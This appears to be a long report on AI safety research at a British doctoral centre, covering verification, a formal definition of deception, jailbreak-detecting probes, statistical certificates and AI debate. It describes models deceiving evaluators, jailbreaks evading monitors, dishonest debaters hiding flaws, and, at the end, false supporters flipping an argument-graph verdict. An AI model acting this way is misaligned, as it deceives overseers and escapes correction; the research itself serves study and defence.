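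A regulator could also use this option in reverse, keeping everything fixed except the protected features, such as ethnicity and sex, and asking a verifier whether any change to them would reverse the decision. Huang and Grote worry that the number of combinations grows exponentially, since being white or being a man might make no difference alone but matter together. But ten yes-or-no features give only 1,023 combinations to try, and a computer could run a small network on all of them almost instantly. This check would miss discrimination through a stand-in such as a postcode. An applicant who suspects that would need to challenge the use of postcodes, which is easier with an argument graph than with a list of changes.

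## The Centre for Doctoral Training and its students' work on frontier models

PhD students did much of the work described in the earlier sections. Patrick Henriksen built VeriNet and DeepSplit with Lomuscio. Benedikt Brückner worked on IoUCert, Gabriel Freedman on ArgLLMs, and Alexander Goodall on shields for reinforcement learning. All four appear as students in the *News* of the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI (STAI CDT), which Imperial shares with King's College London.

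### A centre for symbolic AI

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder of research, funded the Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI under grant EP/S023356/1, as part of a £100 million investment in doctoral centres for AI. UKRI's *How we work in artificial intelligence* lists 16 centres at 14 universities, with about 1,000 students to train over eight years. UKRI's funding averages just over £6 million per centre, and outside partners and the universities together added another £101 million.

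King's College London leads the centre, which would take five yearly cohorts from September 2019, about 65 students in all, according to the college's *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019). STAI CDT's *People* lists Michael Luck of King's as the founding director, Lomuscio as founding deputy director and Toni as one of several founding co-directors. All three have since left the leadership team, and Elizabeth Black of King's is now the director.

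The founders focused on symbolic AI, in which a system works from rules, logical formulas or plans written by people. They argued that a program can check an explicit model for errors, and a person can read it and ask why it led to a decision. MCMAS and argument graphs fit this description well, but neural networks don't. Neural networks already dominated much of AI by 2019, so the centre was training people in methods that most of the field was not using.

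The centre's definition of trust has changed since 2019, when King's College London described trusted systems as ones whose decisions people can have confidence in. STAI CDT now also requires that confidence to be well placed.

### Training and cohorts

The PhD takes four years, and students register at King's or Imperial depending on their main supervisor. Alongside their own research they study symbolic methods, the philosophy and ethics of AI, and how to talk to the public about their work. STAI CDT's *PhD programme* also lists a group project and a hackathon with companies, internships and an annual retreat. The companies helped design the training and have committed more than £1 million. They also supply problems and sponsor some of the projects. In July 2025 the centre's summer school at Imperial drew over 60 people, including some from industry.

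Toni (2020), in *At least 12 PhD studentships available*, advertised at least 12 funded places a year for the next four years. STAI CDT's *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its fourth cohort* (2022) reports 14 new students, and its *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its fifth cohort* (2023) reports 20.

### The last intake and STaR-AI

The original grant paid for five cohorts, the last in October 2023. Black had already led a bid for a successor, Safe, Trusted and Responsible AI (STaR-AI), which was one of 32 outline proposals that UKRI (2023) invited to the final round. The bid still made the case for symbolic AI but proposed to train every student in data-driven AI and in hybrids of the two as well. Its Imperial members were Alessandra Russo, Francesco Belardinelli and Dalal Alrajeh, and did not include Lomuscio or Toni.

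The bid for STaR-AI failed. On the eve of the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit in November 2023, UKRI announced £117 million for 12 centres, including one at York on the safety of autonomous systems and one at Imperial on digital healthcare.

The old centre went on recruiting on a smaller scale. For October 2024, STAI CDT's *Apply Now* listed at least four "aligned" studentships, all at King's. Aligned students join the centre's training but are funded from elsewhere. BT, the telecoms company, was to part-fund one of the studentships. Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence (STAI)* still listed the centre as active in October 2026, which fits, since students who began a four-year PhD in 2023 should finish around autumn 2027.

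King's College London has since revived the STaR-AI name for a doctoral programme of its own. King's says the programme builds on the centre's success and has supervisors from computer science, digital humanities and law. Projects range from new methods for certifying the safety of AI systems to studies of how AI affects people's jobs. King's mentions no partner university in its description, so the joint training with Imperial seems to be ending with the old centre.

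### From logical rules to language models

The first students' projects were close to the founders' plan. In the profiles STAI CDT published, Henriksen was verifying neural networks, Henrik Åslund was using verification to tell safe from unsafe exploration in reinforcement learning, and Sophia Kalanovska was looking for logical rules to describe what a network does. Two others worked on value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act according to human values.

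The students who joined in 2024–25 study a different mix of subjects. STAI CDT profiles 12 of them, and three explicitly mention large language models. Nathalie Kirch studies how these models work internally and how well they withstand attacks, Katharine Sparks combines them with stores of structured facts, and Mingrui Ye uses them in education. Several others work on other kinds of neural networks.

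Some students still use symbolic methods. Omar Adalat is working on shielding, and Basak Kocaoglu is using mathematical logic to study specification gaming, in which an AI system follows its instructions literally but doesn't do what their author wanted.

Students had begun working on language models before the grant ran out. Shuyin Ouyang studied how much the code ChatGPT writes varies between identical requests, and Shahin Honarvar built a test of how reliably language models write code. At the 2024 retreat, two students ran a workshop on language models as decision-makers.

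### A definition of deception

Francis Rhys Ward joined the centre in 2020. According to his Future of Life Institute profile, *Francis Rhys Ward*, he studies the incentives that AI agents have to manipulate people. This problem matters more as language models improve. His best-known result from that time is a definition of deception, which he published in 2023 with Belardinelli, Toni and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*.

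Ward and his co-authors start from the philosophical idea that to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that you don't hold yourself. Nobody knows how to look inside a neural network and find an intention or a belief, so they define both by what an agent does and what it would do if things were different.

This requires a causal model, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Researchers can use it to calculate what would happen if they changed one variable and let the effects follow. In their version, some variables are the decisions of agents and others measure how well each agent does. Roughly, the two definitions are:

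- **Belief.** An agent believes a statement if it acts as it would after observing that the statement was true, and would act differently after observing that it was false.
- **Intention.** An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is part of its reason for acting as it does. To test this, suppose the outcome were guaranteed. If some other course of action would then be at least as good, the agent was acting to bring the outcome about.

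One agent deceives another about a statement if three conditions hold:

1. The first agent intentionally causes the second agent's decision.
2. The second agent believes the statement, and it is false.
3. The first agent doesn't believe the statement.

Suppose an army is defending a town, and only the army knows whether it is strong or weak. Its enemy wants to attack only a weak army, and will attack if it sees a retreat. The army gets 2 points if there is no attack. It gets 1 more point for doing what suits it, which is standing firm if strong and retreating if weak. A weak army gets 1 point if it retreats, because the enemy attacks, and 2 points if it stands firm, because the enemy stays away. So the army's best policy is to stand firm whether it is strong or weak.

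When the army is weak, this counts as deception about the statement "the army is strong". The enemy has a false belief, because it stays away as it would if it had seen that the army was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen the truth. The army also meets the test for intention. If the enemy were certain to stay away, a weak army would do better to retreat, for 3 points, so it must be standing firm to keep the enemy away.

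The third condition holds because the army stands firm whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour reveals no belief about its own strength. Intuitively, though, the army knows that it is weak. The definition gives the right result here, but it can't distinguish an agent that knows the truth from one that has no view.

The conditions exclude some cases that people might loosely call deception. A chatbot that repeats a myth it also acts on elsewhere is wrong but not deceptive, because it fails the third condition. A false impression that is only a side effect of something the agent was doing for another reason fails the first condition.

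In their experiments with language models, Ward and his co-authors used the goal of being evaluated as truthful. This goal rewards whatever the evaluator thinks is true. An evaluator who believes that people use only a tenth of their brains will mark down output that contradicts this. The model then gets a better evaluation by repeating the myth, and if it doesn't believe the myth, all three conditions can hold. The paper also gives conditions for deception that a designer can check on the causal diagram. The team reports that training methods based on these results reduced deception in simple reinforcement-learning agents and in language models.

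The definition is hard to apply to frontier models because a researcher has to decide which variables belong in the diagram and find out what the model would have done in situations that never arose. Researchers can ask a language model the same question in many ways and check whether its answers are consistent, but an inconsistent model may not have a stable belief to find. Ward, Matt MacDermott and others developed the definition of intention further in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024).

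### Measuring goal-directedness

An agent can't intend anything without some sort of goal, and MacDermott has worked on measuring how strongly a system pursues one. He did his PhD under Belardinelli as part of the centre, according to his Imperial College London profile. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that it is reasonable to say something has goals if doing so helps predict what it does. The paper acknowledges the centre's grant, and Everitt is again a co-author.

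Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of an agent's behaviour. One assumes that the agent chooses at random. The other assumes that it pursues a particular goal with some level of skill, and is otherwise as random as possible. For each decision,

score = average of log(probability given to the agent's actual choice) − log(1 / number of options),

where the probability comes from whichever level of skill predicts the agent best. Over several decisions, the scores add up.

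In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Suppose it heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8, and the average logarithm is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½ = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. Other mice would score as follows:

| How often the mouse heads for the cheese | Score |
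|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The last mouse gets the maximum score because always avoiding cheese is as good a sign of a goal as always finding it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that anyone who dislikes this can give such agents a negative score instead.

They prove that doubling all the rewards doesn't change the score, and that an agent always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect. If the goal is unknown, the method tries many possible goals and keeps the highest score. Another result is that if an agent can influence a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, it must be at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. Researchers may therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the outcome.

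The experiments used a 4 by 10 grid, where an agent has to reach a goal in one corner without the wind blowing it over a cliff. As the team made the agent act more randomly, its score fell towards 0. They then kept the agent optimal and made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the official goal fell, because succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always went for the nearest squares, as if it were pursuing a narrower and harder goal.

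This is a long way from a frontier model. The calculation may be impractical for large systems, and it requires running different policies in the agent's environment. The score also depends heavily on which variables the researchers choose. Any system that always responds in the same way to the same input is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it writes would reveal little. If the researchers leave out the variable that the model's behaviour is directed towards, the score may be misleadingly low, so a low score is weak evidence that a model is safe. MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply the method to a network's internal states as well as its behaviour.

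### Looking inside a jailbroken model

Kirch studies jailbreaks by examining a language model's internal states. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. For *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), she, Severin Field and Stephen Casper collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts that used 35 attack methods. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's internal activity as it read a prompt whether the attempt would succeed.

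The probes were accurate on the kinds of attack they were trained on, but often did badly on new kinds. Different attacks seem to work through different mechanisms, so a monitor trained to detect known jailbreaks could easily miss a new one. The study is far from the centre's founding idea, because it has no explicit model to check and its evidence comes from experiments instead of proofs.

### Where graduates went

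Henriksen was the first to graduate, in December 2023, with a thesis on verifying, training and repairing neural networks. Ward's later career is the best documented. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, lists him in its profile *Francis Rhys Ward* as research director of Arrow, a new non-profit in London. He has also worked at the non-profits Redwood Research and LawZero, and at the British government's AI Security Institute. His current interests include model organisms, which are AI models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the problem.

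Richard Willis stayed in academia. STAI CDT's *Q&A with Richard Willis on his upcoming Postdoctoral role* (2025) reports that he was about to join a project led by Yali Du, one of the centre's supervisors, on how well groups of AI agents cooperate. The AI Security Institute was funding the project.

Other students have gained some experience of policy work during their PhDs. Anna Gausen co-wrote a report on generative AI and security for a centre at the Alan Turing Institute, and Israel Mason-Williams won a fellowship that prepares people for careers in European policy.

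None of the jobs listed for Ward or Willis is at a company that builds frontier models, but two careers out of about 65 are too few to show where the centre's graduates usually go. The two are also probably unrepresentative, since people who stay in AI safety research may be more likely to have public profiles than those who join a bank or a software company.

### Imperial's Frontier AI Research Lab

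Imperial's newest doctoral programme in this area works on large models from the start. Thomson Reuters, a company that sells legal, tax and news information, is funding a five-year Frontier AI Research Lab at the university. The partners announced the lab on 2 December 2025 (UKTN, *Thomson Reuters-backed frontier AI lab coming to London*, 2025) and launched it in May 2026. Russo, who was on the STaR-AI bid, directs the lab. Her associates are Jonathan Schwarz, the company's head of AI research, and Felix Steffek, a law professor at Cambridge.

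Ntumba, in *Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London announce new Frontier AI Lab*, reported that the lab has guaranteed funding for several years and plans for more than a dozen PhD students, but did not give the amount of funding. The students' scholarships last 42 months, six months less than a PhD at the doctoral centre, and cover overseas fees. The students can use Imperial's computing cluster and Thomson Reuters data. The lab plans to train large models itself, which few universities can afford. Langley (2026), in *Imperial and Thomson Reuters mark launch of five-year Frontier AI partnership*, reported that a language model meant to compete with the world's best would come out that summer.

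Safety is one of the lab's four research areas, alongside AI agents, model training and effects on society. Imperial College London's *Research areas* describes plans to test whether models withstand hostile inputs, behave consistently in different contexts and keep to their given objectives. The lab also wants to find better ways of recording what people want from a model, including when their wishes conflict, and to study what happens in training when those wishes are uncertain. In its work on agents, the lab studies how they can act independently while people can still oversee and correct them.

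At the launch, Schwarz gave the example of models that tend to answer even when they lack the information, because developers train them to be helpful and agreeable. He wants training to reward them for declining when an answer would be unreliable. That would be valuable to a company whose customers include lawyers, who can get into serious trouble for citing a case that doesn't exist.

Another aim is to let individuals and small organisations adjust a model's values cheaply. This would spread control beyond the few companies that can afford to train a frontier model, but it could also help someone remove a model's safeguards.

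## What formal verification can prove about frontier models

The largest detector that IoUCert verified has 11.3 million weights. A language model with 100 billion weights is nearly 9,000 times as large. Safe Intelligence's H²V has handled image classifiers with 300 million weights, but its soundness depends on an estimate. Verifiers may well close some of this gap in size, but it is also unclear what anyone should prove about a frontier model and what they should assume about the world it acts in.

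### Attention and long answers

Language models are hard to bound partly because they rely on attention, which lets the model use earlier words when it processes a new one. An attention layer gives each earlier word a weight, then takes a weighted average of the numbers that represent those words. These weights depend on the input, unlike the fixed weights in a ReLU layer, so the attention layer multiplies uncertain numbers by other uncertain numbers.

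Suppose two words both have the value 10, and each one's weight could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The weights always add up to 1, so the weighted average is always 10. Interval propagation treats the weights as independent, so it allows anything from 4 to 16. A better method can keep track of the sum, but a large model has dozens of these layers, and any looseness in one layer's bounds widens the ranges that go into the next.

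Long answers make this much worse. A language model writes one token (word fragment) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If loose bounds leave two possible tokens at each of 100 positions, the verifier has to check about 10³⁰ answers.

Outsiders also can't get the weights of most frontier models, and bound propagation and integer programming need those weights. For all these reasons, *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) calls the traditional methods "fundamentally incompatible" with modern language models.

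### What to prove

A faster verifier still needs a specification. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), an international agenda for AI safety research, lists specification and verification as separate problems.

For an image classifier, "the label does not change" is a property precise enough to check. The nearest equivalent for text is that a classifier gives the same answer when someone swaps words for synonyms from a fixed list. With five choices for each word of a 20-word sentence, this property covers about 95 trillion versions. Chaudhary and colleagues still call such properties "toy specifications", because the public needs to know other things, such as whether a chatbot stays safe throughout a long conversation.

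"Do not deceive the user" is much harder to state formally. A simple substitute, "never say anything false", would forbid honest mistakes and allow true statements that mislead. Ward and his co-authors' definition of deception is exact, but nobody seems to have turned it into a condition that a verifier could check on a large language model.

Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, found a way to specify some changes in meaning by describing them in words. Their method works on models that turn both pictures and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and label a picture with the caption whose embedding is most similar. The team starts with a picture of a gyoza, a kind of dumpling, and two captions, "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". They then turn the picture's embedding gradually towards the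 second caption. If φ is the angle, the similarity to any label has the form

a cos φ + b sin φ + c,

so they can calculate exactly where one label overtakes another. In this example the label stays "gyoza" for 77 per cent of the way and then becomes "samosa".

This proof needs no approximate bounds, but it applies to embeddings, not photographs. It leaves out the large network that turns a photograph into an embedding, so a photograph of a real triangular gyoza might produce quite different numbers.

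### An environment without equations

Four numbers and some laws of motion fully describe the cart-pole simulator's world. An agent that reads email and browses the web has no such description, because its next input may depend on what a stranger writes. It would be correct to assume that any text might arrive, but the allowed inputs would then include every possible jailbreak, and very few useful specifications would be true. Even when the environment is fully known, no algorithm can settle every question about behaviour over unlimited time.

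*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that engineers should stop trying to make the large model the trusted part of a machine. In the proposed design, the model turns sensor data into an explicit description, such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead", with an estimate of its uncertainty. Other software reasons from that description. A monitor checks the main controller and, much like a shield, switches to a simpler, verified controller if something goes wrong. Each part has a contract that states its assumptions and what its output should satisfy if they hold.

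Engineers can prove a good deal about the software and the backup controller. But the description may still be wrong, and Zheng and colleagues accept that better perception can't remove all of that uncertainty. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues make a related argument about language-model agents in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume–Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026). They say that enforcing safety in any single layer of an agent is "categorically insufficient", and propose contracts that hold with a stated probability.

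### Lumos

If nobody can prove that a model always behaves well, it may still be possible to estimate how often it does. Lumos is a programming language for doing this. One Lumos program tests whether a model stays safe over a conversation with three questions:

1. A researcher supplies a set of harmful questions and links those with similar meanings.
2. The program picks a question at random, then a question linked to it, then one linked to that, without repeating any.
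3. It puts the three questions to the model in turn, including the conversation so far each time.
4. A separate tool judges the replies. The conversation passes only if all three are safe.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 many times, and calculates a range for the true pass rate from the number of passes.

The range is a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method from 1934. For 95 per cent confidence, its lower end is the pass rate at which a result at least this good would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time. The formula gives these results:

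| Conversations | Passes | Range for the true pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 88.7% to 98.4% |
| 100 | 100 | 96.4% to 100% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.6% to 100% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99.96% to 100% |

If researchers repeated the procedure many times, at least 95 per cent of their ranges would contain the true rate. This is a guarantee about random sampling, so it is much weaker than a proof. Even in the last row, the true rate could still be about one bad conversation in 2,700. The result also applies only to conversations drawn in this way, and someone who wants a harmful answer won't choose questions at random.

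The calculation requires every run to be independent and follow the same probabilities. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore require the judge to start afresh for each run and never change. The model must also stay the same, so a certificate for one version doesn't cover the next.

Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, points out that repeated agreement from an AI judge doesn't show that the judge is reliable, because it may make the same mistake every time. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) offers certificates that allow for imperfect judges, but any bias in the human labels used to produce them also affects the certificates. The paper cautions against relying on them alone when the stakes are high.

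Lumos has been most informative when models do badly. Chaudhary and colleagues found that Qwen-VL, a model that handles images and text, gave unsafe or incorrect driving advice at least 90 per cent of the time for right turns in the rain. They also found, with 95 per cent confidence, that a language model with 4 billion weights had at least a 24 per cent chance of revealing private email information when prompts tried to extract it. The only random part of the email test is the choice of prompts. For each prompt, a verifier called Beaver computes guaranteed limits on the probability of a leak, taking into account everything the model might write.

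Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical certificates are the strongest guarantees anyone can get for deployed language models, because with so many possible prompts, some failures are inevitable. If they are right, the claim "this model never gives a harmful answer" is false, so no sound verifier could prove it.

### Lean4Agent

Another option is to verify the plan an agent follows rather than its network. In *Lean4Agent*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. An agent's workflow is a graph of steps, each with instructions in English and a list of the information it reads and writes. For example, one step might read a bug report and name the faulty file, and the next might open that file and repair it.

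Lean4Agent checks a workflow in three ways:

1. **Structure.** It checks that the steps connect properly, and that no step reads information that no earlier step has produced.
2. **Contracts.** A language model translates each step's instructions into conditions that must hold before and after it. Lean4Agent then tries to prove that earlier steps establish whatever each step needs. If the first step promises only a summary of the bug, the proof fails, because the second step needs a file name.
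3. **Actual runs.** After the agent has run, a mixture of Lean, ordinary programs and an AI judge checks which steps kept their promises, in order to find where the run went wrong.

The contract check gives a proof, but only on the assumption that the language model can do each step correctly when that step's preconditions hold. Formally, this assumption means only that a good result is possible, not that it will happen. If each of 20 steps worked 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole run would succeed only about 82 per cent of the time. The name of the wrong file would also satisfy a contract that requires only a file name.

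Wang and colleagues tested five leading models on 50 hard software problems and 100 questions about AI papers. Workflows that passed verification performed better than those that failed it, by an average of 14.8 per cent on the software problems and 9.1 per cent on the questions. When the team also used the checks on actual runs to revise the workflows, performance on the software problems improved by another 7.5 per cent. This is good evidence that the checks are useful to engineers, but it doesn't show that they make agents safe, because both tests measured whether the agent did its job. A language model wrote the workflows, and those that failed verification may also have been worse in other ways.

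### Guaranteed safe AI and ARIA's change of course

A more ambitious proposal, known as guaranteed safe AI, tries to deal with the specification and the environment directly. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world
- a specification, which says which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which checks a proof that the system's actions meet the specification in the world model

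For example, an AI system might propose a plan for balancing an electricity grid. The world model would predict the plan's effects on supply and demand, and the specification might limit the probability of a blackout. A "gatekeeper" would reject any plan without a valid proof, however clever or opaque the system that proposed it.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, set out in early 2024 to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped its programme, Safeguarded AI, would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

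The programme changed course in its second thesis, published in May 2026. Its director, Nora Ammann, gives two reasons: AI had improved faster than expected, and international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*). Because of the faster progress, ARIA moved £18 million from adapting AI models to building verification tools for models to use. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, by having large numbers of AI agents produce software, hardware designs and control systems with proofs attached.

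Many of these proofs would use certificates, which are hard to find but easy to check. For the self-steering car that halves its distance from the centre of the lane at every step, the certificate can be the distance itself. To prove that the car gets ever closer to the centre, a checker only has to confirm that a single step always halves that distance. For a power grid, a suitable certificate might be far too complicated for a person to write, so ARIA wants AI systems to search for one and a small, trusted program to check it.

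The new plan seems more achievable, because nobody has to agree to it before the tools become useful. But it does less to address the original danger. Verified software can protect a hospital against some attacks, but it doesn't stop a company from deploying a frontier model without a gatekeeper.

### What cheaper proofs change

AI systems in 2026 can write long mathematical proofs that a computer can check. This could remove much of the labour from formal verification. An AI system could search for invariants that show an agent will always be safe, or write the proof that a piece of code meets its specification. Nobody has to trust the system that wrote the proof, because the checker rejects any proof that contains a mistake.

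In a small experiment by Lu, faster searching reduced the number of calls to a verifier but didn't let a program solve more tasks. The program repaired logic circuits with eight inputs, and the verifier tested each attempt. Trying the possible repairs one by one took an average of 1,094 calls, while learning from the counterexamples took about 10. Both methods could solve the same 2,187 tasks. When the rules let the program edit only some parts of a circuit, it could solve just 81, however well it searched.

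A better proof writer still can't prove a property that is false or that nobody has stated. A proof about a grid is only as good as the world model it uses. Ammann acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and check. AI can help draft these too, but Zheng and colleagues insist that a large model should never be the authority on whether its own draft is right.

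There may also be no short proof that a network is robust. Mathematicians usually look for a reason why a theorem is true, but a trained network might be robust to small changes in an image only because billions of multiplications happen to produce that result.

### Lomuscio's lab and Spec27

The Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab has added assistants, agents and vision-language models to its plans, but it doesn't seem to have published a proof about a large language model yet. The recent work of the lab and Safe Intelligence offers different kinds of evidence:

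| Work | What it covers | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with memory (2025) | up to 64 recurrent units in simulated environments | proof |
| IoUCert (2026) | detectors with up to 11.3 million weights, one object per picture | proof |
| H²V (2025) | image classifiers with up to 300 million weights | proof if certain conditions hold |
| Spec27 (2026) | AI applications and agents, including those built on language models | testing |

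Spec27 is Safe Intelligence's tool for systems that its verifiers can't handle. The company's chief executive, Steven Willmott, says that with language models "the models and input spaces are massive", and that customers often have no access to the model (Willmott, in *Spec27*). Spec27 therefore interacts with an application as a user would, without access to its code or weights.

A company first writes down what its application should do, in machine-readable form. A shop might specify that its assistant never offers a refund after 30 days. Spec27 then generates tests of the rule, which could include differently worded requests and attempts to trick the assistant. According to AI Engineer's summary of a talk by Willmott, the specification remains useful if the company later changes the model. As in formal verification, someone has to state the rule precisely. A failed test proves that the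 assistant can break the rule, but even a thousand passes don't provide the guarantee that formal verification would. They also don't give a confidence range like Lumos's unless the tests are random samples from a defined set.

### How much a checker could cover

Optimists can argue that it is enough to verify what a frontier model produces, without verifying the model itself. If a model writes software for an insulin pump and proves that the software never makes the pump deliver more than a safe dose, a small checker can confirm the proof even if the model was trying to cause harm. More capable models should also be able to prove more. Ammann hopes that AI could then work safely in areas where a person now has to check every step.

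The sceptics' best reply is that frontier models mostly produce things with no formal specification, such as advice, research plans and conversation. Even for software, a proof covers only what the specification mentions. The insulin pump might never exceed a safe dose and still send the patient's records to a stranger. Zheng and colleagues, themselves verification researchers, warn that a proof about a model is useful in practice only if someone connects it to what the whole system needs to do.

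Both sides could be right about different risks. The optimists' case is strongest when an AI can cause harm only through a narrow channel that software controls, such as a payment or a command to a machine. A bank could prove that its AI assistant never transfers money without the customer's approval, but that proof wouldn't establish whether the assistant's reasons for recommending a transfer were honest.

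## What argument graphs add to the oversight of frontier models

Suppose a company asks a frontier model to write 50,000 lines of payment software, and the model reports that the software is safe. Nobody at the company has time to read it all, and even someone who did might miss a subtle flaw. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people can't check directly. The problem also arises in training, which partly works by rewarding answers that people judge to be good. If the judges can't tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, training rewards both.

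### AI debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each system answers a question, and the two then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which system gave the most useful true information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

In their example, two systems, Alice and Bob, debate where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears a single line of argument instead of everything relevant to both places. If both debaters are strong, that line is good evidence about the arguments the judge doesn't hear, because each debater has tried to find the other's weakest point. The proposal depends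 on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

A weak judge could settle a dispute about a large calculation by checking one small part of it. If Alice lies about how many prime numbers there are up to a billion, she must also be lying about the lower or upper half of the range. Bob picks the half with the lie, Alice gives a count for each half of that, and they repeat this until they reach a single number, after about 30 rounds. The judge then only has to check whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues prove that ideal debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

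The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and does not cover how they learn to debate well. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to the theory, because developers need to teach a model the right answers as well as check them.

Debate and argument graphs both set arguments against each other, but they differ in most other ways:

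| | AI debate | Argumentative LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the arguments | two systems, each trying to win | usually one model, which writes both sides |
| What settles the outcome | a human or AI judge | a formula, applied to scores from a model |
| What developers train | the debaters | usually nothing, though Toni's group has recently trained the writer and the scorer |
| What the theory guarantees | the right answer wins, if the judge is reliable and the debaters play well enough | the verdict follows from the graph, and a correction never moves it the wrong way |

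The guarantee for the argument graph is easier to achieve, but it holds even if the arguments are false. The same model writes both sides and has no particular incentive to find the flaw in its own case.

### Arguments with a hidden flaw

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when they tried debate with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

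They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in cryptography. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factors because there are none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false, but if she could reliably tell which, she could factor the number. She can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater could make the same objection to a long but correct proof.

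Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, but they could build similar arguments for every physics question they were studying. The debater picks a sub-claim that has about a 50% chance of being true even if his answer is wrong, argues that it supports his answer, and repeats this many times. He ends up with plenty of false but plausible claims to build on, and doesn't know himself which ones are false.

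### Prover-estimator debate and its successor

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If she can't find one, Bob wins. In the RSA example, Bob could give both steps low probabilities. Alice doesn't know the factors either, so she can't show that he is wrong.

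This means that Alice cannot win with some correct arguments. If a proof needs all of its 50 steps and Bob gives each a 98 per cent probability of being right, the chance that they are all right is only about 36 per cent (treating the steps as independent). Alice therefore needs a stable argument, in which small changes to the probabilities make little difference to the conclusion. An honest Bob can still beat unstable false arguments, so this requirement reduces usefulness but not safety. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

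*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Suppose the judge will accept a statistical assumption if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If she is lying about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob has about a one in four chance of catching her by picking one at random, without knowing anything about the papers. If she says that only 50 papers support it, a single false claim would overturn the majority, and his chance could be as low as one in 50. Bob may then object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

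The protocol sets a limit, ρ, on this sensitivity. When Alice is lying, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false sub-claim. They repeat the process on that sub-claim, and after d levels a person checks the one that is left. The chance of catching the lie is therefore at least

(1/ρ)ᵈ.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single run has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie. About 190 runs, each ending in one human check, would catch it with 95 per cent probability. With 99 sub-claims at every level, checking everything would take 970,299 checks.

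In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, and the guarantee holds only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol for these problems can do substantially better if it can only query human judgement. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it is unknown how well real models would split up real questions.

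### A persuasive liar in a small graph

An argument graph has no rule against sensitive arguments, and a capable model could take advantage of that. Suppose the claim "this payment software is safe" is false and starts at 0.5. One attacker, "it sends card numbers to an unknown server", is true and scores 0.9. The model also writes some false but persuasive supporters, which score 0.7 each. DF-QuAD gives:

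| False supporters | Combined support | Final strength | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.400 | false |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.505 | true |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.537 | true |

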